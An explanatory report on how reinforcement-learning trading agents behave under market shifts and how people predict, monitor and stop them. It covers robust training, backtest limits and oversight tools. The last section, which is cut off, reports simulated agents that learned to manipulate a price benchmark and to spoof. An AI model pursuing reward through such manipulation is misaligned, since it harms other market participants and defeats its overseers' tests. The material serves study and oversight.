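# Control of reinforcement-learning trading algorithms when markets change

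## How learned trading programs work and how they are supervised

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides on or carries out trades in shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. For a long time, people wrote the rules that these programs follow, such as buying when the price has risen by more than 1% in ten seconds. Machine learning replaces some of those rules with relationships that a program extracts from data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, and it gradually comes to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the program observes to what it does, which in trading usually means the orders it places.

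*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023 by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), explains how reinforcement learning (RL) differs from other machine learning. In supervised learning, a program learns to predict an answer from examples that include it, such as past order data with the price one second later. A programmer still writes the rule for acting on the prediction, such as sending a buy order if the prediction is "up". In RL, the programmer supplies a list of permitted actions and does not know in advance which of them the program will take in a given market.

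A policy is typically a neural network, a large set of numerical weights. A person can read a written rule to find out what it will do in a crash, but can learn almost nothing about a policy's behaviour by reading its weights. People therefore run the policy in a real or simulated market and watch what it does. Its behaviour there may not be a reliable guide to what it will do next month, because the market may have changed.

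### Selling 10,000 shares in an hour

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 10,000 shares within an hour and gives the job to a reinforcement-learning (RL) agent, the field's term for the program that acts. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) explains RL to investment managers using nearly the same problem, but with an order ten times as large.

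The agent sells into an order book, which lists the outstanding buy and sell orders for the share by price. Suppose the best buyer offers $20.00 and the cheapest seller asks $20.02. (All figures in this example are invented.) The two-cent gap is the spread. Market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, earn their income from it. Depth is the number of shares that buyers want at each price. Here it is 500 at $20.00 and 500 at each cent below that.

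Selling everything at once would use up twenty of those price levels. The average price would be $19.905, and the fund would receive $950 less than if every share had sold at $20.00. That loss comes from market impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Selling 500 shares every three minutes avoids most of it, provided new buyers refill the book between sales, but the fund then spends an hour holding shares whose price may fall. *Reinforcement Learning* (Rubtsov, 2022), a paper on the risks of RL for financial institutions, describes the same trade-off.

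At each step the agent receives four numbers: minutes left, shares left, spread and depth. Together they make up the state. The action is how many shares to sell now, anything from none to all that remain. The reward is a score for the step, and developers do much of their steering through the formula behind it, the reward function. Halperin and colleagues suggest this one:

reward = price received − λ₁ × market impact − λ₂ × inventory risk

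Inventory risk is the risk that the price moves while shares remain unsold. The developers choose the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₂ favours a policy that sells early, while a larger λ₁ favours a more patient one. Rubtsov calls it a subtle but critical point that the reward specifies what people want but not how to achieve it, so the learner may find unexpected ways to maximise it. An emergent strategy is a pattern of behaviour that arises from training without any designer specifying it. It may be a clever selling schedule or illegal conduct, and the reward function alone does not distinguish the two.

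Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the hour:

E_π [ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ]

S is the state, A the action and R the reward. The sum runs over the time steps t, E denotes an average, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two policies with the same average can perform very differently in their worst hour, so Halperin and colleagues consider plain RL often inadequate for finance. They describe versions that subtract a penalty for variance or for losses in the worst cases. Another option is to use the Sharpe ratio as the reward, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns.

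Q-learning, a classic algorithm, shows how the trial and error works. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and then chooses the best actions from there on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The error, shown in brackets, is the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The step size α sets how far one error moves the estimate. For example, if the program has 30 minutes and 5,000 shares left, sells 1,000 and gets a poor price, its estimate for "sell 1,000" in that state falls, and another action may have the highest estimate next time. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries another to collect evidence about it. A real market has too many states for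 a table of estimates, so a neural network computes them or, in other RL methods, outputs the action directly.

Trial and error on a live exchange costs money, so developers can instead train the program in a simulator or on records of past trading. Halperin and colleagues note that learning from records alone is generally harder because the program cannot try an action and see the result. A backtest, which runs a strategy on historical market data, has a similar limit because the recorded prices do not react to the program's orders.

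Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a research project by interns, not a system in live use. The agent used forecasts of short-term price moves to buy or sell towards a target position during the day, in a simulator the team built from historical data. For comparison, the interns wrote a predictable rule by hand. It trades a proportional slice of what remains if conditions look good, trades all of it if time is running out, and otherwise does nothing. The learned policies made more money in the simulator, but one training method produced policies in which a small change in the state could cause a large change in the action. The interns thought the most likely cause was overfitting to noise in the data. Starting training episodes from random states did not fix the problem. A second method gave smoother policies and better profits, and adding memory improved profits again.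 The RL agents still did not always reach the target position on data they had not trained on.

### Frozen and retrained policies

Before the share-selling agent goes live, its developers either freeze the policy or arrange for it to keep learning. Freezing fixes the weights, the list of inputs and the permitted actions, and the reward function is no longer used. A frozen policy responds to the same state with the same action or, if the policy includes chance, with the same probability for each action. Its behaviour can still change a great deal from one day to the next, because the values of its inputs change.

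A frozen policy may still respond well to several regimes (periods in which a market's statistical behaviour is roughly stable) if its training data covered them. A policy with memory is a borderline case of a frozen policy because its weights are fixed, but its action at three o'clock depends on what happened at two.

Retraining also changes the weights. In 2022, AFM saw firms regularly retrain supervised models and pointed out that this could change the models' behaviour. A test result applies only to the version tested, so if the policy updates every night, Monday's stress test may not describe the policy running on Tuesday. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training completely overwrites relationships that a network had learned before. Six months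 of retraining in quiet markets could erase whatever the share seller had learned from the last turbulent week. Freezing the policy prevents this but lets the policy become outdated. Hall thought that deep learning, as of 2024, handled this trade-off worse than people do.

### The spread doubles and the depth collapses

After 24 minutes the agent has sold 4,000 shares and has 6,000 left. Then the spread widens from two cents to four, and the number of shares buyers want at each price falls from 500 to 100. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices stays at $20.01. Before the change, a 500-share sale brought one cent a share less than the midpoint. Now it has to fill orders at five different prices and brings an average of four cents a share less than the midpoint.

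Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it runs. It covers at least four situations that need different remedies.

The plainest problem is unfamiliar inputs. If the training data held no spread above three cents and no depth below 300 shares, training did not determine what the network does when the spread is four cents and the depth is 100 shares. It will still output an order size. The interns' jumpy policies show how sharply the output can differ between neighbouring states. Hall gave an example from image recognition, in which a change in the pixels too small for people to see turned a network's "panda" into a confident "gibbon". He asked whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and observed that a human would find it extremely hard to tell such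 an error from real information. Unfamiliar inputs are fairly easy to detect. A simple check can compare today's spread with the range in the training data, though it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Inputs can also look familiar when what usually follows them has changed. Suppose the training data contained four-cent spreads with thin depth, and in those hours the market nearly always recovered within minutes. The agent learned to wait. Today the buyers have left for good because of bad news about the company. The agent still waits until time runs out, then sells all 6,000 shares at once through sixty price levels, on average 31.5 cents below the midpoint. The sale costs $1,890, compared with $60 in the calm market. A range check would have passed every input, because the news is not among the four numbers. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) explains that such episodes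 are hard to prepare for because markets under stress depart from the historical patterns that firms used to train and validate their models. The training objective adds to the problem by averaging costs. If one training hour in a thousand had gone this way, it would have added less than two dollars to the average cost, and training would have had little to correct.

The agent's own orders also move the market. In the deep book, a sale of 500 shares used up only the orders at the best price. In the thin one, each sale pushes the best price down by five cents until new buyers arrive, and the next state the agent receives includes that lower price. *AI in Trading* (2026), published by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body of firms in the wholesale markets, describes a hypothetical RL agent that treats short-term price moves as signals, including those its own orders have caused.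 The agent trades faster in response and pushes the price further. A backtest cannot reveal this loop, but a simulator in which prices respond to orders can, to the extent that its builders have modelled the response well.

Other traders adapt to a program's behavior. An agent that sells 500 shares every three minutes leaves a pattern, and a competitor who spots it can sell just before each sale. Hall uses the term "flow-analysis traders" for people who trade on expected supply and demand. If they foresee more selling, they will sell an already cheap asset and drive its price further from fair value. AFM's 2026 study adds that when a few firms dominate trading, they can more easily signal their identity implicitly, which makes it easier for strategies to adapt to specific counterparties. Some traders may also deceive the program deliberately. In spoofing, a trader creates a false impression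 of supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. AFM warned in 2023 that models that rely heavily on the order book are vulnerable to spoofing because the false orders feed directly into their predictions. Historical data are of little help here because they cannot contain other traders' reactions to a program that did not yet exist.

Losses in a bad hour often have all of these causes at once, so they are easy to misdiagnose. A team that blames "unusual conditions" and retrains the agent on the latest data addresses the unfamiliar inputs, but not the agent's own effect on prices if the recorded prices used in training still do not respond to its orders.

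### Predicting, noticing and stopping

A trading program is controllable when the people responsible for it can predict what it will do, notice when it does something else, and stop or correct it in time. For the share-selling program, predicting means knowing beforehand how it will respond to a four-cent spread. Noticing means that a person or an alarm detects within minutes that sales have stalled or that each one costs four times as much as before. Stopping it may involve a kill switch, which cancels the program's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more. Someone on the desk then still has to sell the remaining 6,000 shares, in the same thin market and with less time.

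Developers do most of the predicting, since they choose the reward function, the training data and the tests. Rubtsov says that before deployment, senior executives should ask them where the data came from, whether the model ignores transaction costs or market impact, and whether there are conditions in which they do not expect it to work well. If the developers name such conditions, the trading desk can watch for them.

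The trading desk runs the program and is best placed to notice a problem and stop it. According to FMSB, whose review draws on discussions with its member firms, human traders supervise current trading systems and intervene in them. FMSB wants every market-facing agent to have a clear owner of the code and a separate "business owner" who oversees its use and risk.

Risk and compliance staff set limits and look for misconduct. Their main preventive tool is the pre-trade control, an automatic check, such as a price collar or maximum order size, that can block an order before it reaches the market. FMSB stresses that these checks sit outside the AI layer, so they work even if the model fails. They limit the damage from any single order, but they are blunt. For example, a limit of 1,000 shares per order allows every 500-share sale, whether the order book is thin or deep. These checks also can't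 catch an agent that waits when it should trade, because there is no order to block. Detecting that requires a monitor that compares the agent's progress with its schedule, which is an example of what FMSB calls detective controls.

Trading venues and brokers control access to the market and can refuse orders, but they see only the orders, not the policy that produced them. Regulators are further removed from trading. They set duties, inspect firms and ask questions afterwards. In 2023 the AFM said it expects firms to be able to explain why they sent their orders. In the EU, a regulation known as RTS 6 sets out the detailed testing and control duties. In February, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), gave national supervisors a briefing on how to oversee algorithmic trading. The briefing touches on AI. In May, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued a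 non-binding toolkit for supervising all types of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) summarises the toolkit.

Sources disagree about how far firms must be able to explain or predict what a trading algorithm does. The firms that AFM interviewed in 2022 were mostly not worried about explaining their models. They said an algorithm should be judged on its orders and trades, however it arrived at them. FMSB similarly argues that attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models will run into practical limits, so firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. AFM, however, said that when an algorithm seems to disturb the market, somebody has to explain its behaviour before anyone can judge whether it was legitimate. Hall was stricter. He argued that a manager who picks a highly complex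 engine over a simpler one is responsible if the difference between the two causes trouble. He also concluded that no technique fully removes the worries about predictability and adaptability, so trading algorithms need internal stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch.

The firms' position is convincing for price forecasts, because anyone can check a forecast a second later. It is weaker for a policy, whose mistakes can take much longer to show. The share-selling program makes its mistake at minute 24, when it starts to wait, but most of the cost appears at minute 60.

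### How much reinforcement learning is in live use

Firms disclose little about this, and outsiders have to piece together an answer from surveys that mostly asked about something else.

Discussions of this subject usually start with AFM's 2022 investigation, which is now dated. It covered a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms, which AFM warned does not represent the whole industry. These firms used machine learning in 80 to 100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures. Nearly all of it was supervised learning that predicted prices, while people wrote the rules for acting on those predictions by hand. The models typically had hundreds of input variables, and sometimes thousands. AFM found no RL in use, although most of the firms thought it might become a promising technique.

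AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (March 2026) is the newest survey with a figure for RL and uses responses from the first half of 2025. Of 323 firms, 170 used AI or planned to within a year. Thirteen reported using RL, which is 29% of those using machine learning and 4% of all respondents; 36 reported supervised learning. The survey combines fund managers, investment firms, trading platforms and proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). It does not specify what the thirteen use RL for, so some may use it in research or for something other than trading. AFM remarked that the results fit its earlier findings. They do match on the lead of supervised learning, but the number of firms reporting RL rose from zero to thirteen. That rise may indicate growth, but it cannot serve as a growth rate because the two surveys covered different populations.

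ESMA's EU-wide survey probably missed the firms that matter most here. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports 836 uses of AI among 728 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. It gives no breakdown for RL. Only eight of the respondents were Dutch, although the Netherlands is home to many proprietary traders. In AFM's survey, 26 of these traders used AI or planned to, and 65% of those, or about 17 firms, used it to optimise the parameters of trading algorithms. That is more than the number of trading uses ESMA counted in the whole EU.

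FMSB says that AI in trading mostly sits in small modules of larger systems, such as price forecasts or measures of liquidity, and that none of it runs fully autonomously. FMSB is an industry body describing its own members, and its RL examples are illustrations, not reported cases. AFM's April 2026 study supports the weaker claim that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. A Crisil Coalition Greenwich study found that 15% of traders at asset managers and similar investors in North America already used in-house AI to execute trades (reported in InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders*, 2025), but that figure covers AI in general, not RL specifically. A few institutions have said publicly that they use RL, including the Royal Bank of Canada, which has an RL agent for executing orders.

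Researchers publish far more about RL trading than firms disclose, so most of what outsiders can learn about how RL policies behave comes from academic work. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) reviews 167 such publications. The surveys count firms and uses, but they don't measure the share of orders or trading volume that comes from RL policies, or record whether the policies in use are frozen or still learning.

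## Testing learned strategies across a change in the market

Developers of a learned policy usually divide their market data by date. They train on the oldest part, choose among versions of the policy on a later part (the validation data), and keep the newest part for a final test. If the market changed between the training period and the test period, the final test also shows how the policy performs after the change. In a simulator, developers can also change one feature of the market at a time. Researchers have recently used both methods to study market makers, a portfolio policy and policies whose own orders move prices.

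### A market maker that trained in balanced markets

A market maker does best when buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. If buyers dominate for a while, it keeps selling, ends up owing shares it doesn't have, and loses money as the price rises. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) tested what happens when such periods begin without warning. They used a simulated order book and no historical data. Orders arrive at random and no other trader has a strategy, so the researchers know exactly what changed.

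The researchers trained a market maker with deep Q-learning. It chose among six pairs of quotes, which let it, for example, match the best price on both sides or bid one price step higher. Its reward was the gain on each trade relative to the midpoint, minus a penalty that grew with the square of its inventory. A hard limit kept the inventory between −8 and 8 units. The researchers compared this market maker with GLFT, a formula that sets quotes from inventory, volatility and the rate at which quotes are filled.

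The learned policy earned more than GLFT at similar levels of risk when each incoming market order (an order that trades immediately) was equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. The researchers then moved the share of purchases away from 50% and held it at the new level. GLFT began to lose money at a deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the learned policy at about 10.

Hidden changes did more damage. Moret and Lillo let the share of purchases jump at random to a new value between 20% and 80%, with each regime lasting about 60 market orders on average. Over 100 simulated runs, the policy lost an amount equal to 39% of what it had earned in the balanced market, and its results varied more than three times as much from run to run. In one run shown in detail, the inventory repeatedly hit its limit, and profits fell during those stretches.

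The researchers then trained a new policy in the switching market and gave it two extra inputs. One was a running estimate of the current share of purchases and how long that share had lasted. The other compared how close the policy's own buy and sell quotes were to the front of their queues. The new policy earned 37% of the balanced-market profit, and its results varied about as little as the old policy's had in balanced markets. Because the training and both inputs changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The running estimate also had an advantage it would lack on a real exchange, because it assumes that the share of purchases stays constant for a while and then jumps, which is how the simulator generates it.

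The new policy stayed profitable when the average regime lasted anywhere from 15 to 240 market orders. Profit fell by 6.1% when the average length itself varied from regime to regime, and by 15.8% when the direction of the imbalance also tended to carry over into the next regime. Further training, concentrated on the scenarios where the policy had done badly, raised average profit by 14% and 17% in these two tests and cut its variation by a quarter. Because this training used the same two kinds of scenario as the tests, the gains are weak evidence of how the policy would perform in unfamiliar conditions. The share of purchases also stayed between 20% and 80% throughout, so the tests don't show what the policy would do in a panic where 95% of market orders are sales.

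### News signals in the tariff shock

Extra inputs may work less well outside a simulator, where they aren't guaranteed to fit the market. *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested them on real prices. The RL agent managed a portfolio of 20 large US stocks and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index. It trained on data from 2023 and 2024 with PPO, a method that improves a policy in small steps. A language model, which placed no orders itself, read each day's news and company filings and scored them on measures such as how positive the news was and whether reports conflicted.

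Yang compared four versions of the agent. The baseline received prices and technical indicators. The others also received the news scores, economic data such as bond yields and expected volatility, or both. Yang used the first half of 2025, when US tariffs disrupted the markets, for validation and the calmer second half for the final test. Each figure below is the average Sharpe ratio of five training runs.

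| Inputs | Tariff shock | Calmer half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic data | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

The news scores seem to hurt the agent's performance during the shock and help it afterwards. This may be because news about individual companies contains little information about a shock that hits all of them together. But five runs are too few to be sure, and none of the differences Yang tested was statistically significant. Holding SPY through the calmer half-year would have given a Sharpe ratio of 1.76, higher than that of any version of the agent.

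The data also do not fully support the title. Yang calls a signal valid if it ranks stocks roughly in the order of their later returns. The abstract reports a rank correlation above 0.15 on data held out from training, but the table with values that high covers the training years, and those values are average correlations divided by their variability. The correlations themselves averaged 0.04 or less. In February 2025, the only later month with a published check, the ranking score was negative and the signals got the direction right only 25% of the time. The policy may therefore have failed because its signals had stopped working. That would still be a failure under distribution shift, but a more ordinary one than making bad trades from valid signals.

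### Training against the worst case

Robust RL leaves the inputs alone and changes the goal of training. The developers choose a set U of market models, and training looks for the policy with the best result in whichever of those models is worst for it:

max over π of min over P in U of E_π,P [ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ]

Each P is one market model, which gives the probability of every possible next state after each state and action.

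At minute 24, the share seller from the earlier example has 6,000 shares left and faces a thin order book. Suppose the training set contains one market where the missing buyers return within minutes and another where the book stays thin. Waiting costs $60 if the buyers return and $1,890 if they don't. Selling 500 shares every three minutes costs at most $240 in either market, provided that new orders refill the thin book between sales. If the book stayed thin in one hour out of a thousand, ordinary training leads to waiting, which costs about $62 on average. Robust training ignores how often each market occurred and selects the strategy with the lower worst-case cost. This is steady selling, at $240 rather than $1,890, although in nearly every hour it costs the fund up to $180 more than waiting.

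The result depends heavily on the set of market models the policy is trained to withstand. A set that is too small may leave out the market the policy later faces, while one that is too large makes the policy give up profit to guard against things that can't happen. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, studied this excessive caution in the case of market impact. The usual sets in robust RL are symmetrical, so a set that allows a large purchase to push the price up must also allow it to push the price down by the same amount.

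In mathematical terms, let u be a list of changes to the probabilities of the possible next states. The changes add up to zero. A symmetrical set contains every u whose size ‖u‖ is at most β. Ma and Huang use this condition instead:

Σₙ ‖u − uₙ‖ ≤ β

The set is an ellipse whose foci are chosen points uₙ. If the developers place the foci in the direction the order pushes the price, the set can leave out many of the implausible moves. The paper derives a formula for the worst u for several versions of this set, so training needs only a correction term in each update, not a separate search for the worst case.

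The agents trained on a year of historical prices ending on 9 May 2022, without market impact. The test ran from 9 June to 9 December 2022 and used a reconstructed order book to give larger orders worse prices. The table shows the Sharpe ratios. The momentum strategy, which is not learned, bets that recent price moves will continue.

| Asset | Momentum | Ordinary RL | Robust RL, symmetrical set | Robust RL, ellipse |
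|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| SPY | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

The elliptical set beat the other RL methods on all three assets. On Meta, the symmetrical set turned a good result into a loss, which fits the idea that it makes a policy too cautious. Momentum had a higher Sharpe ratio than the elliptical set on SPY, although Ma and Huang write that their method always had the highest. Momentum also had the smallest drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) on every asset. In a separate portfolio test with up to about $200 million, market impact changed the ordinary agent's final result more as the sums grew, while the robust agent's result changed little. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their approach cannot rule out excessive caution in theory, but they expect a smaller set to make it less likely.

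### Market makers in the Covid shock

In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied robust training to market making in two heavily traded US stocks, Apple and Tesla, and two that trade much less, McCormick and Twilio. Every minute, the agent chose the prices and sizes of a buy quote and a sell quote. It trained on 144 trading days from 2019. The validation data ended on 28 February 2020, and the test covered the next 48 trading days, when Covid disrupted the markets. A separate test in calm market conditions used only data from 2019.

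Neural networks learned a statistical model of the next minute from data, and the set of markets contained every model within a chosen distance of it. A second setting controlled whether the worst case concentrated on a few bad outcomes or spread over many. The researchers trained policies with different settings and used the validation data to pick one with high profit and one with a high Sharpe ratio. The baseline was the same kind of agent with ordinary training. The Covid test gave the following results, with the Sharpe ratio first and the average profit second.

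| Stock | Ordinary RL | Robust RL, picked for profit | Robust RL, picked for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.87 / 419 | 4.55 / 468 | 5.52 / 207 |
| Tesla | 1.57 / 1,394 | 2.41 / 1,547 | 3.95 / 1,067 |
| McCormick | −0.73 / −669 | −0.74 / −610 | −0.79 / −721 |
| Twilio | −0.08 / −74 | 0.43 / 92 | −0.27 / −152 |

Robust training raised the Sharpe ratio for both heavily traded stocks, whichever way the researchers picked the policy. The policies with the highest ratios earned less, and the Apple policy with a ratio of 5.52 earned only half as much as the ordinary one. These policies mostly posted smaller orders and cut them further towards the end of the day. On Twilio, one robust policy turned a small loss into a profit, while the other, picked by a different method, doubled the loss. Every version lost money on McCormick. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust training helps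 most where there are plenty of chances to trade.

Some of the ordinary RL policies also did no worse in the Covid test than in the calm 2019 test. On Apple, ordinary RL had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in 2019 and 1.87 in the Covid test. On Tesla, the ratios were 1.56 and 1.57. The market had changed, and the paper's charts show a larger gap between training and test data in 2020. For these two stocks, robust training improved policies that already worked, which is weaker evidence in its favor than improving policies that had failed.

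Like any backtest, this one relies on an assumption about how the market would have responded to quotes that nobody posted. Chen and colleagues calculate the chance of a trade from the distance between the quote and the midpoint. Their model leaves out competing market makers and adverse selection, the risk of trading with people who know more about where the price is going. A market maker who keeps buying from better-informed sellers in a crash could do much worse than in the backtest.

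### Changes outside the chosen set

A robust policy's worst-case guarantee covers only the markets in the set. Chen and colleagues ran simulations that give some idea of what can happen in other markets. They trained policies in a calm simulated market and then changed one feature at a time. In their equations, prices, order arrivals and order sizes can vary within the set, but the formula that converts a quote's distance into its chance of trading is fixed. One test changed that formula so that quotes traded less often.

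Average profit fell by nearly four fifths under both policies, from 1,885 to 429 for the ordinary policy and from 1,845 to 384 for the robust policy, which was picked for its Sharpe ratio. Robust training still reduced risk, since profits varied 29% less than under the ordinary policy and the average drawdown was 44% smaller. Caution learned for one kind of shock can evidently carry over to another, but the theory does not determine how much will carry over or whether it will be enough. The policies earned least in this test, which changed the kind of formula that the Covid test had to rely on.

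Developers can add markets to the set, but they must first be able to describe them, which is hard when the change will come from competitors adapting to the policy. Each addition may also reduce profit in ordinary hours, as the symmetrical set did on Meta. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can catch some of the markets that the set leaves out.

### Staying profitable and staying predictable

All these scores measure profit and risk. The people responsible for a trading program also need to know what it will do, which they can't learn from a good score. The difference can be unclear in papers on robustness, because "robust" and "stable" may describe either the profits or the behaviour.

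In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a calm market, the robust policy's profit varied about 20% less than the ordinary policy's, but the distance of its quotes from the midpoint varied about a third more. When quotes found fewer counterparties, the robust policy moved them about 10% further from the midpoint than the ordinary policy did, but when buyers outnumbered sellers, it moved its buy quotes about 7% closer. Both reactions may be sensible, but a supervisor who knew only that the policy was cautious could not have predicted which way the quotes would move.

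A trading strategy can also be predictable and still lose money. Chen and colleagues tested a fixed rule that always posts quotes of the same size at the same distance from the midpoint, and it lost money in seven of eight tests on real data.

The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, was another source of unpredictability in Yang's results. The five runs of the price-only agent used the same code and data and differed only in their seed. Their Sharpe ratios in the tariff shock averaged 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.62. This standard deviation is larger than the largest gap between the average scores of the four versions. A firm that tests one run, then retrains with a new seed and deploys the retrained agent, may be running a rather different policy from the one it tested.

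Researchers can study a policy's behaviour by mapping the value it assigns to different situations, as Moret and Lillo did for their regime-trained policy. The estimates fall as inventory nears its limit, and the estimated value of holding shares rises when buyers dominate, as an experienced market maker would expect. But the maps don't show what orders the policy would place, and they may not hold far from their reference state, a calm market with a narrow spread and no inventory.

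A direct test of predictability would be easy to design. Before a stress test, the people who will supervise the policy would write down the range of orders they expect in each scenario. Afterwards, they would count how often its orders fell outside that range, whether or not the policy made money. None of the four papers reports such a test. Without one, a profitable result under a market shift is only indirect evidence that anyone could have controlled the policy.

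### What a passed test certifies

Suppose a policy comes through ten market crises without failing, where failing means losing more than its owner can accept. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of surviving n independent crises is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%

A policy that succeeds in ten crises out of ten could therefore still have a failure rate of one in four. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 5% would take 59 independent crises without a failure, far more than can be expected in modern electronic markets. Four stocks in March 2020 count as only one independent crisis, as do the 48 days of the test. One crisis without a failure leaves an upper limit of 95%, which gives almost no information about the failure rate.

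Simulators can supply any number of independent runs. A hundred runs without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 3%. That figure applies to the simulated market, and extending it to the real market requires an argument that the two are similar. The same caveat applies to the stress tests that regulators require.

For ordinary trading days, the usual question is whether a profit could be luck. The t-statistic divides the average return by its margin of error, and a common threshold is 2. For an annual Sharpe ratio SR measured over T years, it is roughly:

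t ≈ SR × √T

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. The best result in Ma and Huang's table, a Sharpe ratio of 2.48 on Meta over half a year, gives a t-statistic of about 1.75. The gap on SPY between 1.69 for momentum and 1.60 for their own method is too small to be statistically significant.

Fast strategies can reach the threshold sooner. A market maker with an annual Sharpe ratio of 10 would need about two weeks. But the formula assumes that returns are independent and that the market stays the same while the data accumulate. Excellent results over two weeks are good evidence only about the market in that period. Four years of data may mix several regimes, and the average may not describe any of them.

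Backtesting many strategies on the same data makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Suppose 100 unrelated strategies with no skill are each tested on the same year of data. Their measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, and the best will have a ratio of about 2.5 on average. A developer who reports only that strategy is reporting luck, a problem known as backtest overfitting. The effect is smaller when the strategies are similar, but RL makes it easy to test many of them, because every new seed, reward weight or stopping point for training is another attempt.

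To choose a prompt (the instructions for the language model), Yang compared six on data from January 2025. The winning prompt's signals had a positive ranking score and predicted the direction correctly 71% of the time. In February, the ranking score was negative and the success rate was 25%. One month is little data, so the figures for both months may be noisy, but a drop would be expected if the January result owed a lot to luck.

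The best protection is a final test period that nobody looks at until every choice has been made. Yang did this for the second half of 2025. Recording how many versions the team tried also helps readers judge how impressive the best one is. Neither precaution works fully for famous crises. Anyone who designs a trading policy in 2026 already knows what happened in March 2020, and researchers whose methods failed in that period have less reason to publish them.

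### How much a 1% change can cost

Theorists can estimate how much any market change of a given size could reduce a policy's expected total reward, without testing the policy in one changed market after another. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which compares a fixed policy's expected total reward V in one market model with its expected total reward V′ in another. The size of the change, ε, is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event in the next step. If each step is a minute, a 1% change can alter what happens in about four minutes of a 390-minute trading day.

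Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and R_max. The lemma then gives this limit:

|V − V′| ≤ γ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the largest possible total is R_max × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or 100 times the maximum reward. A 1% change in one step can alter the expected future total by at most 1% of that, or one maximum reward. But the change applies at every later step as well, and the discounted weights of those steps, 0.99 + 0.99² + …, add up to 99. Even for a 1% change, the limit is therefore 99 times the maximum reward, which is almost uninformative because the policy could never have earned more than 100 times the maximum.

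Worst-case limits like this one generally overstate typical losses. This one overstates even the worst case, because it counts some of the same losses more than once. If a market gives the maximum reward at every step, adding a 1% chance per step of entering a permanent state with no reward cuts the expected total from 100 times the maximum reward to about 50 times, and no 1% change can cause a much larger loss.

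Real market changes usually do less harm than the one in this example, since liquidity tends to return and some changes even help. Moret and Lillo's regime-trained policy lost only 6.1% and 15.8% of its profit under changes absent from its training, and the ordinary Apple policy did better in the Covid test than in the calm one. But similar evidence also includes a market maker that went from steady profit to loss when hidden regimes appeared. We cannot use the lemma to predict which of these cases a new market will resemble, and we cannot measure ε for a future market.

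The limit depends heavily on the discount factor. Chen and colleagues use 0.90 per minute, and the same 1% change then gives a limit of 9% of the largest possible total. This small limit doesn't make their policy safer, because a loss half an hour away counts for only about 4% of its size, so the calculation mostly ignores late losses. Moret and Lillo's regime-trained policy uses 0.999 per order-book event, and the limit is then useless because it is ten times the largest possible total.

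A shorter task reduces the possible loss because a mistake has less time to affect later results. An algorithm that sells shares over 20 decisions and then stops can lose at most about 10% of its largest possible total to a 1% change, even if late decisions count as much as early ones. A market-making algorithm that decides every minute all day has no such limit unless someone checks or stops it during the day.

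## An agent that learned to manipulate a price benchmark

A learned policy can do well on every test of profit and risk and still make its money illegally. Researchers have trained such policies in simulated markets. One agent traded at a loss to move a published price on which it had a larger bet, and another learned spoofing.

### A bet on the average price

A financial benchmark is an estimate of a price or rate that contracts can refer to. The best-known benchmark scandal concerned LIBOR, an interest rate behind more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks supplied the figures for it, although they could gain or lose money depending on the result. Regulators and market participants then pushed for benchmarks calculated from real trades. These are harder to manipulate, but a trader can still move them by trading at distorted prices.

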